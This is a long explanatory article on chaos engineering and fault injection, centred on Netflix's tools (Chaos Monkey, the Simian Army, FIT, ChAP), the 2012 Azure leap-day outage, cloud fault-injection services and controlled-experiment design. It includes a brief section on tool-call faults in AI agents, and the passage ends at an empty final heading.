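# Chaos engineering and fault injection as tests of how automated systems fail

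## What fault injection tests, and the systems it is used on

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose, for instance by stopping a server or delaying a reply, to find out how the rest of a computer system responds. Chaos engineering, which engineers at Netflix named and described in the 2010s, is a form of fault injection that uses controlled experiments, preferably on the live system that serves real users. The main object of study is the software that has to detect a broken part and work around it, which can succeed but can also spread the damage.

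In late September 2014 Amazon rebooted about a tenth of its cloud servers to close a security hole. Some of them held Netflix's databases. According to InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* (2014), which relies on Netflix's own figures, 218 of the company's more than 2,700 database servers were rebooted and 22 of those did not come back. Netflix's automation detected the missing servers and replaced them with little human help, and Netflix reported no downtime that weekend. Its engineers had practiced for a year by deliberately shutting down database servers with a tool named Chaos Monkey, writing the replacement software as they went.

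Two and a half years earlier, the same sort of automation had disrupted Microsoft's cloud, then named Windows Azure. Customers' programs ran in virtual machines, software imitations of a computer that share a physical server. A small program inside each new virtual machine created a security certificate valid for one year, and computed the expiry date by adding one to the year. On 29 February 2012 that produced 29 February 2013, which does not exist, and the program stopped. A monitoring program on the physical server waited 25 minutes for a signal from it, then restarted the virtual machine and waited again. After three failed waits it reported the server's hardware as faulty, although the hardware was sound. The management software then followed its normal procedure for a failed server and restarted the virtual machines on other servers, where each needed a new certificate and hit the same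 bug. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012) explains that a preset limit on the number of suspect servers in each cluster of about 1,000 stopped the cascade.

The repair caused a second outage. Microsoft's engineers tried a corrected package on one server without checking the network connection, then sent it to every server in seven clusters at once, skipping the usual staged rollout. The package contained an incompatible networking component, which took every virtual machine in those clusters offline, including those that had been healthy.

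### A service made of services

A large website or app is a distributed system, in which many computers do one job by exchanging messages. Engineers usually divide the work among separate programs, called microservices, each with its own team. O'Reilly's *Chaos engineering*, a book-length text by Netflix engineers, follows one request through a small imaginary system with seven services, A to G. A phone app contacts D, which handles requests from outside. D needs information from C and F. C calls A, F calls B and G, A calls B, and both B and G call E. The app gets its answer only when all these calls have either returned or run out of time. Real systems have far more calls.

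Such a system is often partly broken, even when each service is reliable. Suppose that each service works 99.9 per cent of the time and that faults strike independently. All seven then work at once 0.999⁷ of the time, or 99.3 per cent. For 100 services the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, about 90.5 per cent, so something is out of order for more than two hours of an average day. Faults are not always independent, though, and the leap-day bug hit many servers on the same evening. The parts also keep changing. Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) report in *Chaos Engineering* that engineers at Netflix release new code and alter settings hundreds of times a day.

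### How a service works around a broken part

Programmers protect a call between two services in several ways. A timeout makes the caller stop waiting after a set time, such as one second. A retry sends the request again, perhaps to a different server. A fallback replaces the missing answer with something acceptable. For example, if the bookmark service, which stores where a viewer stopped a film, is down, Netflix can start the film from the beginning. A circuit breaker counts failed calls and, once there are too many (half of the last 20, for example), stops calling the bookmark service for some seconds and uses the fallback immediately. Viewers then wait less, and the overloaded service receives fewer requests.

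Other protections work on whole machines or sites. Redundancy means keeping spares: Netflix's database holds three copies of all data, and a replacement server refills itself from the surviving copies. Failover moves work from a broken component or site to a healthy one, as when Netflix redirects viewers from its servers in Northern Virginia to those in Oregon or Ireland. The control plane is the software that manages other software by starting, stopping and configuring it. Microsoft's example is the program that restarted virtual machines on new servers on leap day. (Basiri and colleagues use "Control Plane" in a sense of their own, for everything in Netflix's service except the streaming of the video itself.)

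Each of these rests on an assumption about the fault. Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines, set out the assumption behind retries in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). He conjectured that most faults left in well-tested software are transient. They arise from odd timing or a temporary shortage, and the same operation will probably succeed on a second attempt. He called these Heisenbugs, and called faults that recur every time Bohrbugs. The leap-day bug was a Bohrbug, so restarts could not fix it before the date changed, and the rule that treated three failures as proof of bad hardware did not allow for it. Redundancy protects against faults that strike one copy at a time, so servers that all run the same faulty code cannot back each other up.

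Protections that are each reasonable, and could each pass their own tests, can also cause a failure together. O'Reilly gives a hypothetical example based on real events. A customer's phone loses its signal, stores several hundred requests and then sends them all at once. One server receives them all and, as designed, falls back to answering from a local store of recent results. This takes less work, so its processor load drops, and an automatic scaling rule removes the server as spare capacity. The other servers take on its share of requests. Meanwhile, another service has timed out and returned a less personalised page, so the customer reloads. Other customers get similar pages and reload too, more servers switch to stored results, and the rule removes servers even faster until the few that remain collapse. A service further along has no fallback for this, and the whole app stalls.

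### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard vocabulary. A failure is an event in which the service that a system's users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years before producing one. Many errors never cause a failure. For example, a dead bookmark service is a fault in Netflix's system, but the system as a whole has not failed if viewers still find and watch their films.

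*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which a fault led to an error and then to a failure. HDFS, a widely used system for storing files across many machines, gives each block of data a version number and keeps a queue of blocks that need a second copy. The fault was in the code, which did not update the version number in the queue when a user added to a block. The outdated number was the error, and it did no harm while only one storage machine was running. When a second machine joined, the system requested a copy of the old version, and every request failed because the first machine held only the new one. The block was left with a single copy, so one broken disk could destroy it.

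In this taxonomy, partial failure means that users lose some functions and keep others. Engineers who run online services use the term more loosely, for any period when some parts of a system are broken or slow while the rest keep running.

### Why the code for rare errors is weak

Every ordinary request at Netflix runs the normal path through the code, so a mistake there shows up quickly. As Colyer (2019) points out in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, the timeouts, retries and fallbacks run much less often, so there is less reason to trust them. A fallback written two years ago may call a service that has since changed, and nobody will find out until the fallback is needed.

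Yuan and colleagues took a random sample of 198 serious failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data, and traced each from cause to effect. Forty-eight were catastrophic, meaning that they hit all or most users. In 92 per cent of those 48, the software correctly signalled a non-fatal error, but the code for handling it did the wrong thing. Yuan and colleagues judged that simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 per cent the mistake was trivial: a handler that was empty or only wrote a line to a log, one that shut down the whole cluster on almost any error, or one that the programmer had marked as unfinished. A handler of this last type took down a working cluster of 4,000 machines, according to a letter to ACM Queue, a magazine for software practitioners.

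The 92 per cent figure needs some care. These systems are designed to survive the loss of components, so a fault that brings one down has almost by definition got past an error handler, and the study did not count the times handlers worked. The sample also came from databases of software bugs, which leave out many configuration mistakes. The 58 per cent figure does not depend on either point, and is hard to explain except as neglect.

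Basiri and colleagues cite the 92 per cent figure in their case for injecting faults into live systems. The study supports that case less directly than it may seem, because many of the failures could have been found before release. Three machines or fewer were enough to trigger 98 per cent of them, and a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code, could trigger 77 per cent. But 77 per cent of the failures needed more than one triggering event, usually in a particular order, and a tester who injects one fault at a time will miss many of those.

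### Where the method came from

In the early 1970s the programmer Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known errors in a program to see how many its author would find. He borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose supervisors put artificial aircraft on radar screens to keep the operators alert. Harlan Mills of IBM turned it into a statistical method. If testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and 40 real ones, they have presumably found 80 per cent of the real faults too, and about 10 remain. The estimate depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, and Weinberg admitted that nobody could imitate real bugs as well as they could imitate aircraft.

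Hardware engineers began injecting faults in the same decade, at first by shorting connections on circuit boards and watching the effect. Later they built equipment that exposed chips to heavy radiation. Researchers then found that software could imitate many of these disturbances more cheaply by corrupting a value in memory or dropping a network message. The aim was to check dependability, meaning whether a machine tolerated the faults it was supposed to tolerate.

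In a 1985 paper, Gray analysed seven months of failure reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems. After excluding some disc failures and new products with early faults, he attributed 42 per cent of the remaining failures to administration (maintenance, operation and configuration), 25 per cent to software and 18 per cent to hardware. New and changing systems failed most, so he advised customers to install proven hardware and software and then leave it alone. But he also found that a high percentage of outages came from known bugs whose fixes had not yet been installed, which was a reason to make changes as soon as possible. Most of Tandem's customers waited to install fixes.

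Basiri and colleagues argue that an internet company cannot wait in this way because it competes by adding features and improving performance. If its system changes constantly, evidence of reliability goes out of date, and the company has to keep collecting more.

### What chaos engineering adds

Basiri and colleagues define chaos engineering as experimenting on a distributed system "to build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production", where "production" means the live system. They give four principles for these experiments.

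1. Pick a measure of normal service as users experience it, and predict that it will hold steady. Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second. Processor load would be a poor choice, since it can rise without any viewer noticing.
2. Inject events that happen in the world, such as crashed servers, slow replies, malformed requests and surges of traffic.
3. Experiment on the live system. No test copy reproduces real customers and real settings exactly, and some faults appear only when services interact. In one that Netflix met, a service returned a momentary error, a cache stored the error as though it were an answer, and other callers went on receiving it.
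4. Automate the experiments and keep repeating them, because confidence in an old result decays as the system changes.

The 2019 revision of *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, an online statement of the method, adds the duty to keep the harm to customers small.

O'Reilly distinguishes chaos experiments from ordinary tests by what the engineer knows beforehand. A test checks whether a stated property holds, while an experiment is meant to reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to state. The distinction holds best for an experiment's first run, because one that runs automatically every week with the same fault and the same prediction has effectively become a test.

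Most chaos engineering experiments are less random than the name suggests. They start from a specific prediction and compare users who meet the fault with similar users who do not. Chaos Monkey does pick its servers at random, but only in working hours, when engineers are there to respond. If engineers are sure that an experiment will cause serious trouble, O'Reilly advises them to repair the weakness before running it.

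### AI agents and their tools

Since the mid-2020s engineers have also applied fault injection to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model, a program that produces text, that works on a task in steps by using other software. At each step the model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs, for example to query a database or delete a file. The program around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024, is a common interface for this exchange. A server lists its tools with a description and the inputs each one expects, and any agent whose software supports the protocol can call them. A tool call can go wrong in the same ways as a call between two services. Some faults are explicit, such as a timeout, an error message or a refusal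 of permission. Others are silent, such as a well-formed result that is wrong or incomplete. In an ordinary service, programmers decide in advance how the software will respond to an error and write the response in code that others can read and test. An agent's designers can fix some responses in the same way, but the model largely determines whether the agent tries again, looks for another route, asks a person or carries on regardless, and its answer may vary from one run to the next.

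## How faults are put into a running system

Engineers can inject faults into a running system at several levels, from taking a whole site or server offline to making one call fail for one customer. The level determines what kind of failure neighbouring programs encounter. When a service loses a dependency, it may get an immediate refusal, an error message, or no response until its timeout expires, and each of these triggers different recovery code.

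### Chaos Monkey

Netflix built Chaos Monkey after it began moving to rented servers. In August 2008 a corrupted database stopped the company from shipping DVDs for three days. According to Netflix's *Completing the Netflix Cloud Migration* (2016), the company then decided to replace large central machines, any one of which could stop the whole system if it failed, with many smaller ones that could take over from one another. It rented them from Amazon Web Services (AWS) and shut down the last of the streaming service's own data-centre equipment in January 2016.

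A power cut in a rack, a broken disk or a network fault can remove a rented virtual machine (which Amazon calls an instance) without warning. Netflix's engineers could not prevent this, so they built Chaos Monkey to shut down instances so often that every team had to prepare for it. Ciancutti (2010), writing on Netflix's blog, counted it among the first systems the company's engineers built on AWS. He argued, in a passage Jeff Atwood quotes in Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey*, that an ability to survive faults probably won't work in an unexpected outage unless engineers test it constantly.

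Netflix runs each service as an auto-scaling group, a set of identical instances that Amazon's software keeps at the right size. According to *The Antifragile Organization* (Tseitlin, 2013), Chaos Monkey reads a list of the running services once an hour and terminates instances chosen at random, using Amazon's ordinary interface. The group should then detect the loss and start an identical replacement. The terminations expose any service that keeps its only copy of some data on one machine, or that needs a customer's requests to keep reaching the same machine.

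*Chaos Monkey released into the wild* (Bennett and Tseitlin, 2012) announced the tool's public release and described its settings. By default, Chaos Monkey runs from 9am to 3pm on weekdays that are not holidays. Each group of instances has a set probability of termination. A probability of 1 terminates one instance every working day, and a probability of 0.2 terminates one a week on average. If each day's outcome is independent, a group set to 0.2 loses no instances in about a third of five-day weeks (0.8⁵). Netflix applied the tool to every service whose owner had not opted out, and over one year it terminated more than 65,000 instances in the company's live and test systems. Bennett and Tseitlin write that most of the time nobody noticed but that some terminations still revealed surprises. They do not say how many.

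The daytime schedule makes the tests less realistic. A Netflix engineer quoted on the blog High Scalability pointed out that viewers mostly watch in the evening, so office hours are the company's quiet time. A service that survives losing a server at 11am may not have enough spare capacity to do so at 9pm.

Netflix published Chaos Monkey's source code in July 2012 under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and change it (The Register, 2012). Version 2.0, released in October 2016, runs only through Spinnaker, Netflix's software for releasing new code, which allowed it to work on Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Amazon's. InfoQ's *Chaos Monkey 2.0 Runs via Spinnaker* (2016) notes that Netflix also removed support for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. The old version could disrupt a machine without terminating it, but version 2.0 can only terminate instances,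 according to *Chaos Monkey*, a guide from Gremlin, which sells fault-injection software.

Terminating a machine through Amazon's interface does not normally test what happens when a machine disappears without closing its connections. The operating system usually has time to shut down and close them, so callers learn at once that the machine has gone. Netflix saw the other kind of failure in the summer of 2012, when a storm made one of Amazon's sites unavailable. According to Netflix engineers quoted by SiliconANGLE (2012), the load balancer, the program that shares out incoming requests, kept the dead machines on its list and went on sending them a large amount of traffic. The engineers would have expected calls to those machines to fail immediately with a message that there was no route, but the calls hung. A caller whose request hangs holds on to its memory and its connection until a timeout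 releases them.

Some tests kill a program but leave its machine running. Riot Games, the maker of *League of Legends*, published a sample script that lists the running copies of a service, logs in to their machines, ends some of the processes, and waits until the cluster reacts. The operating system keeps running and can refuse new connections immediately, so the fault is even clearer to callers than when a server dies.

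### The Simian Army

*The Netflix Simian Army* (July 2011), by Yury Izrailevsky and Ariel Tseitlin, who directed Netflix's cloud systems, describes a family of tools. Besides Chaos Monkey, two of them inject faults. Latency Monkey delays traffic between services, and Chaos Gorilla simulates the loss of an availability zone, one of the separate sites that make up an Amazon region. Most of the others look for things that are wrong and remove them.

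| Tool | What it looks for | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity Monkey | Instances that break Netflix's rules, for example by running outside an auto-scaling group | Shuts them down, so that the owner has to relaunch them properly |
| Doctor Monkey | Failed health checks and other signs of trouble, such as processor load | Takes the instance out of service, then terminates it once the owner has had time to find the cause |
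| Janitor Monkey | Resources that nobody uses | Disposes of them |
| Security Monkey | Security weaknesses, and certificates close to expiry | Terminates the offending instances |

These four tools are themselves automated systems that can shut things down, and they do not test recovery. An error in one of them could cause a failure, as the monitoring software's wrong diagnosis did in Microsoft's leap-day outage. Doctor Monkey's waiting period lets a person overrule a wrong diagnosis before the instance is gone. Conformity Monkey deliberately causes trouble by shutting down instances outside auto-scaling groups. These instances are not replaced automatically, so the service has less capacity until somebody acts.

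Izrailevsky and Tseitlin wrote that parts of the Simian Army existed but "much remains an aspiration". Two years later, Tseitlin reported that engineers still ran Chaos Gorilla by hand because the software for moving load away from a failed zone was unfinished. Netflix introduced each new monkey first in a test copy of the system, then for some months on live services whose owners had volunteered, and finally on every service that had not opted out.

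Tseitlin explains that Netflix needed Latency Monkey because a server that answers slowly, or succeeds only some of the time, is harder to detect than a dead one and may stay in service. A dead server is relatively easy to handle, since its group can replace it. Latency Monkey imitated slow and unreliable servers by adding a delay or an error at the receiving end of a call. With a long enough delay, engineers could make a service look dead to its callers without stopping it. But the delay reached every service that called the slow one, including those whose timeouts and fallbacks did not work. Andrus, Gopalani and Schmaus (2014), in *FIT*, write that the tool had "bitten our developers" and left them wary of using it. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that when he arrived at the company only Chaos Monkey was in use, and that Latency Monkey was too dangerous.

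According to Gremlin, Netflix publicly released only three Simian Army tools besides Chaos Monkey: Janitor, Conformity and Security Monkey. All three enforce rules, while Latency Monkey and Chaos Gorilla, which inject faults, stayed in-house. Netflix later stopped maintaining the project. In Kim (2019), *Why did Netflix retire the Simian Army project?*, a thread on the project's mailing list, Ed Bukoski of Netflix answered that separate tools could develop independently and use different technologies. Chaos Monkey became a separate program, and a new service, Swabbie, took over Janitor Monkey's work. Conformity Monkey's checks moved into Spinnaker, where teams see broken rules on the same screen they use to release code.

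### Zones and regions

Tseitlin describes two ways Chaos Gorilla could disable a zone. It could terminate every instance there, as Chaos Monkey does to single instances, or it could cut the zone's network links to everything outside, leaving its servers running but able to reach only each other. Hung calls like those in the 2012 storm come from this second kind of failure. It is also harder for databases, because copies keep running on both sides of the cut and each side has to decide whether it may still accept changes.

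Chaos Kong goes one step up, to the loss of a whole region. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirect the region's customer requests to other regions. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) acknowledges in a footnote that the exercise "only simulates" the loss. While the requests are redirected, the engineers watch whether the total number of video starts stays on its usual curve. Afterwards they move the customers back. Basiri and colleagues report that Netflix runs the exercise once a month.

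When Netflix empties a region, it tests whether redirecting traffic works and whether the remaining regions can carry the extra load. But the emptied region is healthy, so its databases can keep sending their latest changes to the other regions, and its servers can finish the requests they have already accepted. The engineers also know about the move in advance, so the exercise is a weak test of how quickly they would recognise the real loss of a region.

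A regional outage often affects only some of the region's services. On 20 September 2015 DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, became unreliable in the Northern Virginia region, and more than 20 other Amazon services that depended on it failed too. Some of the internet's largest sites were intermittently unavailable for six to eight hours. Netflix reported a brief dip in availability in the affected region before it moved its traffic away, and credited its Chaos Kong exercises with limiting the disruption. This is the company's own account, but the credit is plausible, because moving traffic out of a region does not require knowing exactly which services there are broken.

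### Failure Injection Testing

Andrus and colleagues built Failure Injection Testing (FIT), which Netflix announced in October 2014, to get Latency Monkey's realism without its indiscriminate effects. FIT injects faults into individual calls, and engineers then watch whether a failure follows. For example, they can test whether viewers can still play films when the bookmark service is down.

1. An engineer specifies the fault and its scope, for example that calls to the bookmark service should fail for one test account. The FIT service sends this to Zuul, the gateway through which every request from a customer's device enters Netflix's systems.
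2. Zuul compares each incoming request with the specification. If the request comes from the test account, Zuul attaches a tag that describes the fault.
3. The tag travels with the request. When the first service calls a second and the second calls a third, each passes the tag on, so it reaches services that the customer's device never contacts directly.
4. Netflix's services share a set of Java libraries for calling other services, reading stored results and querying databases. Hooks in these libraries check the tag. If it names the call that the program is about to make, the library either raises an error in place of the call or waits for a set time before making it.
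5. The calling service now has to cope with its own timeout, retry or fallback. Untagged requests on the same servers proceed normally.

Because the tag marks a request rather than a machine, engineers can choose which users the fault affects. They usually start with one account or device, then move to a small percentage of live requests, and may end at 100 per cent.

Engineers also need to know which calls they can break, so another Netflix system traces requests through all the services and lists every hook along the way. FIT's users combine these hooks into scenarios, one of which fails everything outside the minimum set of services that streaming requires. Netflix's device testers automated a check for this scenario with a program that turns the faults on, opens Netflix on a real device, browses several lists and starts a video. In 2014 they were extending the check to fail each service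 along the path one at a time.

*Automating chaos experiments in production*, the 2019 paper on ChAP, the platform that Netflix later built on top of FIT, defends offering only two types of fault, errors and delays. To a caller, many faulty releases of new code look like a service that returns errors, and many shortages of processor time, memory or network capacity look like a slow service. Engineers can therefore test how a caller handles these problems without reproducing them.

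Small delays can cause problems too. In an experiment that Netflix described in 2015, engineers added a 30-millisecond delay to traffic between Subscriber, the service that handles user accounts, and its cache, first for 20 per cent of the traffic and then for 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, the number of video starts deviated from normal. One remedy was to reduce the number of requests another service could handle at once.

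Errors and delays injected at the caller, however, leave out much of what happens in a real failure. FIT raises its error in place of the call, so the called service never receives the request. In a real outage, the request may arrive and take effect, and only the reply gets lost. If the request was to charge a customer, a retry after the real fault could charge twice, whereas a retry after FIT's fault is harmless. A delay before the call makes the caller wait but adds no load to the called service. A real slowdown often comes from an overloaded service, and retries make the overload worse. Neither type of injected fault produces a wrong answer that looks right.

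A test on one account shows whether a fallback exists and works, but Hochstein points out that some problems appear only when many calls fail together, for example when the service behind the fallback cannot handle the sudden load.

FIT also adds code to every service that it can disturb. Hochstein, who otherwise favours the method, showed his audience an error log in which FIT's own code had caused an unintended fault by trying to use a missing value while checking whether a request matched a scenario. He advised testing the injection code very thoroughly, especially when it is in a library that every application loads.

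### Injection in the network

FIT works well at a company where most services are written in Java and share the same libraries. According to Hochstein, fault injection became harder at Netflix as some teams moved from Java to Node.js, which runs JavaScript, others changed the protocol for calls between services, and others moved from virtual machines to containers, a lighter way of packaging programs. Each new language needs its own hooks, which someone has to maintain.

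Engineers can also inject faults into the communication between programs. At the lowest level, they instruct a machine's operating system to delay or discard some of the packets, the small units of data that networks carry. This affects every program on the machine, whatever language it is written in, and it imitates cut cables, congested links and calls that hang. TCP, the internet's standard transport protocol, resends lost packets, so a program on a link that loses a few per cent of its packets usually sees slow replies and no errors. Packets don't identify the customer, so an engineer can slow traffic to a server or an address but not the requests of one account.

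A service mesh works one level higher. A proxy, a small program that handles all incoming and outgoing calls, runs beside each copy of a service, and a central program sends the proxies their instructions. Because a proxy reads whole requests, it can delay a chosen percentage of them or return an error code itself. Istio, a widely used open-source mesh, supports both. Engineers don't have to add hooks to the services' code, whatever language it is written in, and the caller receives something very close to what a malfunctioning service would send.

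A mesh's proxy handles only network traffic, so it cannot make a function inside a program fail or detect whether the program used a fallback after an error. Engineers can confine a fault to one customer by tagging requests, as in FIT, but each service then has to copy the tag from the request it receives onto the calls it makes. The mesh cannot do this by itself because it has no way to match outgoing calls to incoming requests.

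### The cloud providers' services and open-source tools

Netflix had to build its own tools, and its engineers could only simulate the loss of a region. Cloud providers can offer more because they own the data centres. Amazon launched AWS Fault Injection Simulator, now AWS Fault Injection Service, in 2021. According to youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog on software engineering, its main faults are stopping or terminating instances, cutting a server off from its disk volume, delaying or dropping network traffic, and forcing a managed database to switch to its standby copy. An experiment is a template that specifies an action, a target, the permissions it runs with, and an alarm that stops it.

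In the database fault, the customer orders the switch to the standby. The experiment therefore shows whether the standby takes over and the applications reconnect, but not whether Amazon's monitoring would have noticed a database that was failing slowly.

The blog also describes an experiment that blocks network connections to a subnet, and likens it to a managed version of Chaos Kong. The comparison is loose, because a subnet is a range of addresses inside a single availability zone, and an engineer would have to block subnets in every zone to approach the loss of a region. The Amazon action is also harsher in one respect. Unlike Chaos Kong, it cuts connections, so the application has to cope with calls that get no answer.

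Microsoft's Azure Chaos Studio also dates from 2021. It can inject faults into Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes, open-source software that runs containers across many machines and restarts those that die. According to youngju.dev, Google has no official product of this kind and recommends that its customers use Chaos Mesh, an open-source tool for Kubernetes. Chaos Mesh and a similar project, LitmusChaos, run inside the customer's own cluster, where they can kill containers, disturb the network between them, use up processor time and memory, and make disk reads fail. Because they act on Kubernetes itself, the same test can run on any provider's cloud, but they cannot disrupt the provider's own databases or power supply.

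Engineers have injected faults deeper in the system than any of these catalogues requires. O'Reilly's book on chaos engineering suggests setting servers' clocks to different times, raising errors inside randomly chosen functions, imitating disk errors in the driver software, and deleting part of the data in a message queue. Clock changes seem to be used less than they should be. Microsoft's engineers would have found the certificate bug before their customers did if they had set a test server's clock to 29 February 2012 and started a virtual machine on it.

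Even Netflix had injected far fewer kinds of fault than Basiri and colleagues recommend. They say that its experiments had so far covered only hardware and software faults, such as dead instances, slow calls and failed calls. Changes to settings while the system is running, or to the data that passes between services, were still ideas for future experiments. Such changes are among the most common ways engineers break their own systems, and a damaged value in a settings file may raise no error.

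## How an experiment is set up and its result read

After injecting a fault, engineers have to find out whether it does any harm. Jones, a Netflix engineer, recalls in *Testing in production the Netflix way* that the company's early experimenters started the fault, hoped for the best and watched graphs together. Watching graphs is enough to catch large failures. But if a fault stops one customer in a hundred from watching, the total number watching falls by 1 per cent, which is easy to miss on a graph that rises and falls all day.

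Basiri and colleagues treat chaos engineering as a controlled experiment. Engineers predict that their measure of normal service, the steady state, will stay the same in both a control group of users, which they leave alone, and an experimental group, which gets the fault. Then they inject the fault and try to disprove the prediction by looking for a difference between the groups.

Engineers always predict that the fault will not disrupt the steady state, because the timeouts and fallbacks are meant to prevent that. One clear disruption refutes the prediction, but an uneventful run does not prove it. According to *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the harder it is to disrupt the steady state, the more confidence engineers can have in the system, but this is true only if the experiment was large enough to detect a disruption.

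### Choosing the measure

Around 2008 Netflix's engineers watched hundreds of measurements by hand, which worked for tens of servers and thousands of devices. Netflix TechBlog's *SPS* (2015) explains how they settled on one, video starts per second (SPS). It is close to what customers pay for, and it moves noticeably when something goes wrong on the servers, on the devices or in the app. It is also predictable: in each region it peaks in the evening and is lowest in the early morning, with more daytime viewing on holidays.

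Processor load is much harder to interpret. It can rise without any viewer noticing, and it can fall while customers get nothing, because a server that immediately returns errors does very little work. In *A Sticky Situation*, a 2021 talk about Netflix's experiments, Tucker gives the example of an engineer who sees processor load rise by 3 per cent after a change and cannot tell whether the change is safe. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to trying out new software on a small share of users, warns that measures like this cause false alarms and that staff may then ignore the check or turn it off.

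Netflix's engineers record processor load and response times during an experiment, but they do not use these internal measures to state its prediction. The measures can reveal that a service is in trouble while its callers' fallbacks hide the problem from customers. Engineers may then stop the experiment even if stream starts per second (SPS) has not changed.

SPS counts a video that takes ten seconds to appear the same as one that starts at once, and it doesn't reflect whether a viewer's recommendations are stale. It also covers only the services that help a customer play something. Tucker said that Netflix did not yet run this type of experiment on its sign-up services, because it could not monitor sign-ups well enough to notice any harm. Other businesses need other measures, and Basiri and colleagues suggest completed purchases per second for a shop.

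SPS is especially useful when a fault produces no error message. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes a manual repair that accidentally emptied part of the data feed behind Netflix's catalogue, so some titles would not play. Netflix's checks on new code found nothing because no code had changed. The company now tries each new version of the catalogue on a small share of live traffic before publishing it. Amados's team found SPS more reliable than response times or error rates for these trials, since a service can return wrong data without registering an error.

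### Failing the bookmarks service, step by step

Netflix runs its comparisons on the Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP). *Automating chaos experiments in production* illustrates ChAP with a test of the prediction that people can still start videos when the bookmarks service fails. The service being observed, named API, calls the bookmarks service on behalf of customers' devices and runs on 180 servers in the example.

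1. An engineer specifies the fault (calls to the bookmarks service fail), the service to observe (API) and the size of the experiment (1 per cent of users in each group).
2. ChAP uses Spinnaker, Netflix's release software, to create two small copies of the API cluster. One per cent of 180 servers is 1.8, so each copy gets two. ChAP gives them the original cluster's current settings before they start. One copy is the baseline and the other is the canary, the usual word for servers that receive a change first, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. Neither copy has any traffic yet, because other services find API by looking up its name in a directory and the copies have different names.
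3. ChAP starts a program that counts successful and failed video starts and downloads for each group and reports them every second. Netflix's main monitoring data is typically five minutes old, which is too slow if customers are suffering.
4. ChAP announces the experiment to Zuul, Netflix's gateway. Zuul picks 1 per cent of users at random for the baseline and another 1 per cent for the canary, and tags all their requests. The tag on a baseline user's requests redirects calls for API to the baseline copy. The tag on a canary user's requests redirects them to the canary copy and also, through FIT, makes every call to the bookmarks service return an error.
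5. While the experiment runs, the engineer can compare the two groups on a dashboard. It shows video starts as counted by Netflix's servers and by the devices, along with request rates, response times, errors and processor load on the two copies.
6. At the end ChAP withdraws its announcement. Zuul stops redirecting requests and injecting faults, and Spinnaker deletes both copies.
7. Kayenta, a Netflix program for comparing new software with old, tests the recorded measurements for differences that chance is unlikely to explain.

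FIT could already fail calls for 1 per cent of users without any copies. But their requests would be spread across all 180 servers, making up about one in every hundred that each server handled, so the servers' own measurements would hardly change. On the canary's two servers, every call for a bookmark fails. They behave roughly as all 180 would if the bookmarks service went down for everybody, at about nine-tenths of the usual load per server (1.8 servers' worth of requests on two servers). The experiment can therefore reveal problems inside API that occur only when many calls fail together, while 99 per cent of users are unaffected.

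The copies do not include the services that API calls, so the experiment is a weak test of what a fallback does to them. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues (2017) describe such a failure in *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments*. Service A normally calls B, which calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors, B's fallback doesn't work, and B returns errors too. A's fallback is to call C directly, which adds to C's load until it collapses. They expected ChAP to find such problems before they caused an outage. An experiment on a small share of users could reveal that B's fallback is broken and that A has started calling C. But it would add so few calls that C would probably cope, and an engineer who looked only at SPS would not learn that C could collapse.

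### What the control group rules out

Without a control group, an engineer would have to compare SPS during the fault with SPS before it. Google advises against before-and-after comparisons because time is one of the biggest causes of change. A release on a Monday, for example, could mean comparing a working day with a weekend. At Netflix, a harmful fault that starts at 5pm could go unnoticed because viewing is rising towards its evening peak. A harmless fault that starts at 11pm could look damaging because viewing falls as people go to bed.

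A forecast removes part of this problem. Netflix's alarms compare SPS with a limit that moves with the recent trend, because no fixed limit suits a measure that rises and falls every day. The Netflix TechBlog describes a case in which the moving limit detected a sharp drop but then raised false alarms for a while when SPS recovered quickly. No forecast can allow for an unrelated network fault that begins in the same minute as the experiment. In a controlled experiment, the evening rise and the network fault affect both groups at the same time and in much the same way. Zuul assigns users at random, so the groups should also contain similar mixes of people and devices, apart from chance differences.

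The baseline copy is needed because the canary's servers have just started, so their caches are empty and their memory is in a different state from that of servers that have run for days. An engineer who compared the canary with the original 180 servers might blame the bookmarks fault for an effect of having just started. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends creating the baseline at the same time and size as the canary and giving it the same amount and type of traffic. Zuul also redirects the baseline users' requests in the same way, so the fault is the only planned difference.

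Each user stays in one group for the whole experiment, which Netflix's engineers call stickiness. Tucker explains that the company's usual tests of new releases send individual requests to the new servers. If a request fails, the customer's device tries again, probably reaches an ordinary server and succeeds, so the problem barely shows. In ChAP, the fault affects the second attempt too.

Stickiness also exposes problems that appear in a later request. In a test that Tucker describes, engineers moved the service that prepares playback information to a new protocol, and one list in its reply came out in a different order. The reply caused no error, but the next request, for the licence to play the video, failed. ChAP stopped the test after about a minute. The drawback of stickiness is that customers in the canary group cannot escape the fault by trying again.

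A control group does not help when both groups share the damaged part. The baseline and canary copies use the same databases and networks, and Google warns that both can get worse together. If the canary's fallbacks overloaded a shared database, both groups would lose video starts and the difference might stay near zero. Engineers therefore need to check the absolute level of video starts as well as the difference.

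### Reading the comparison

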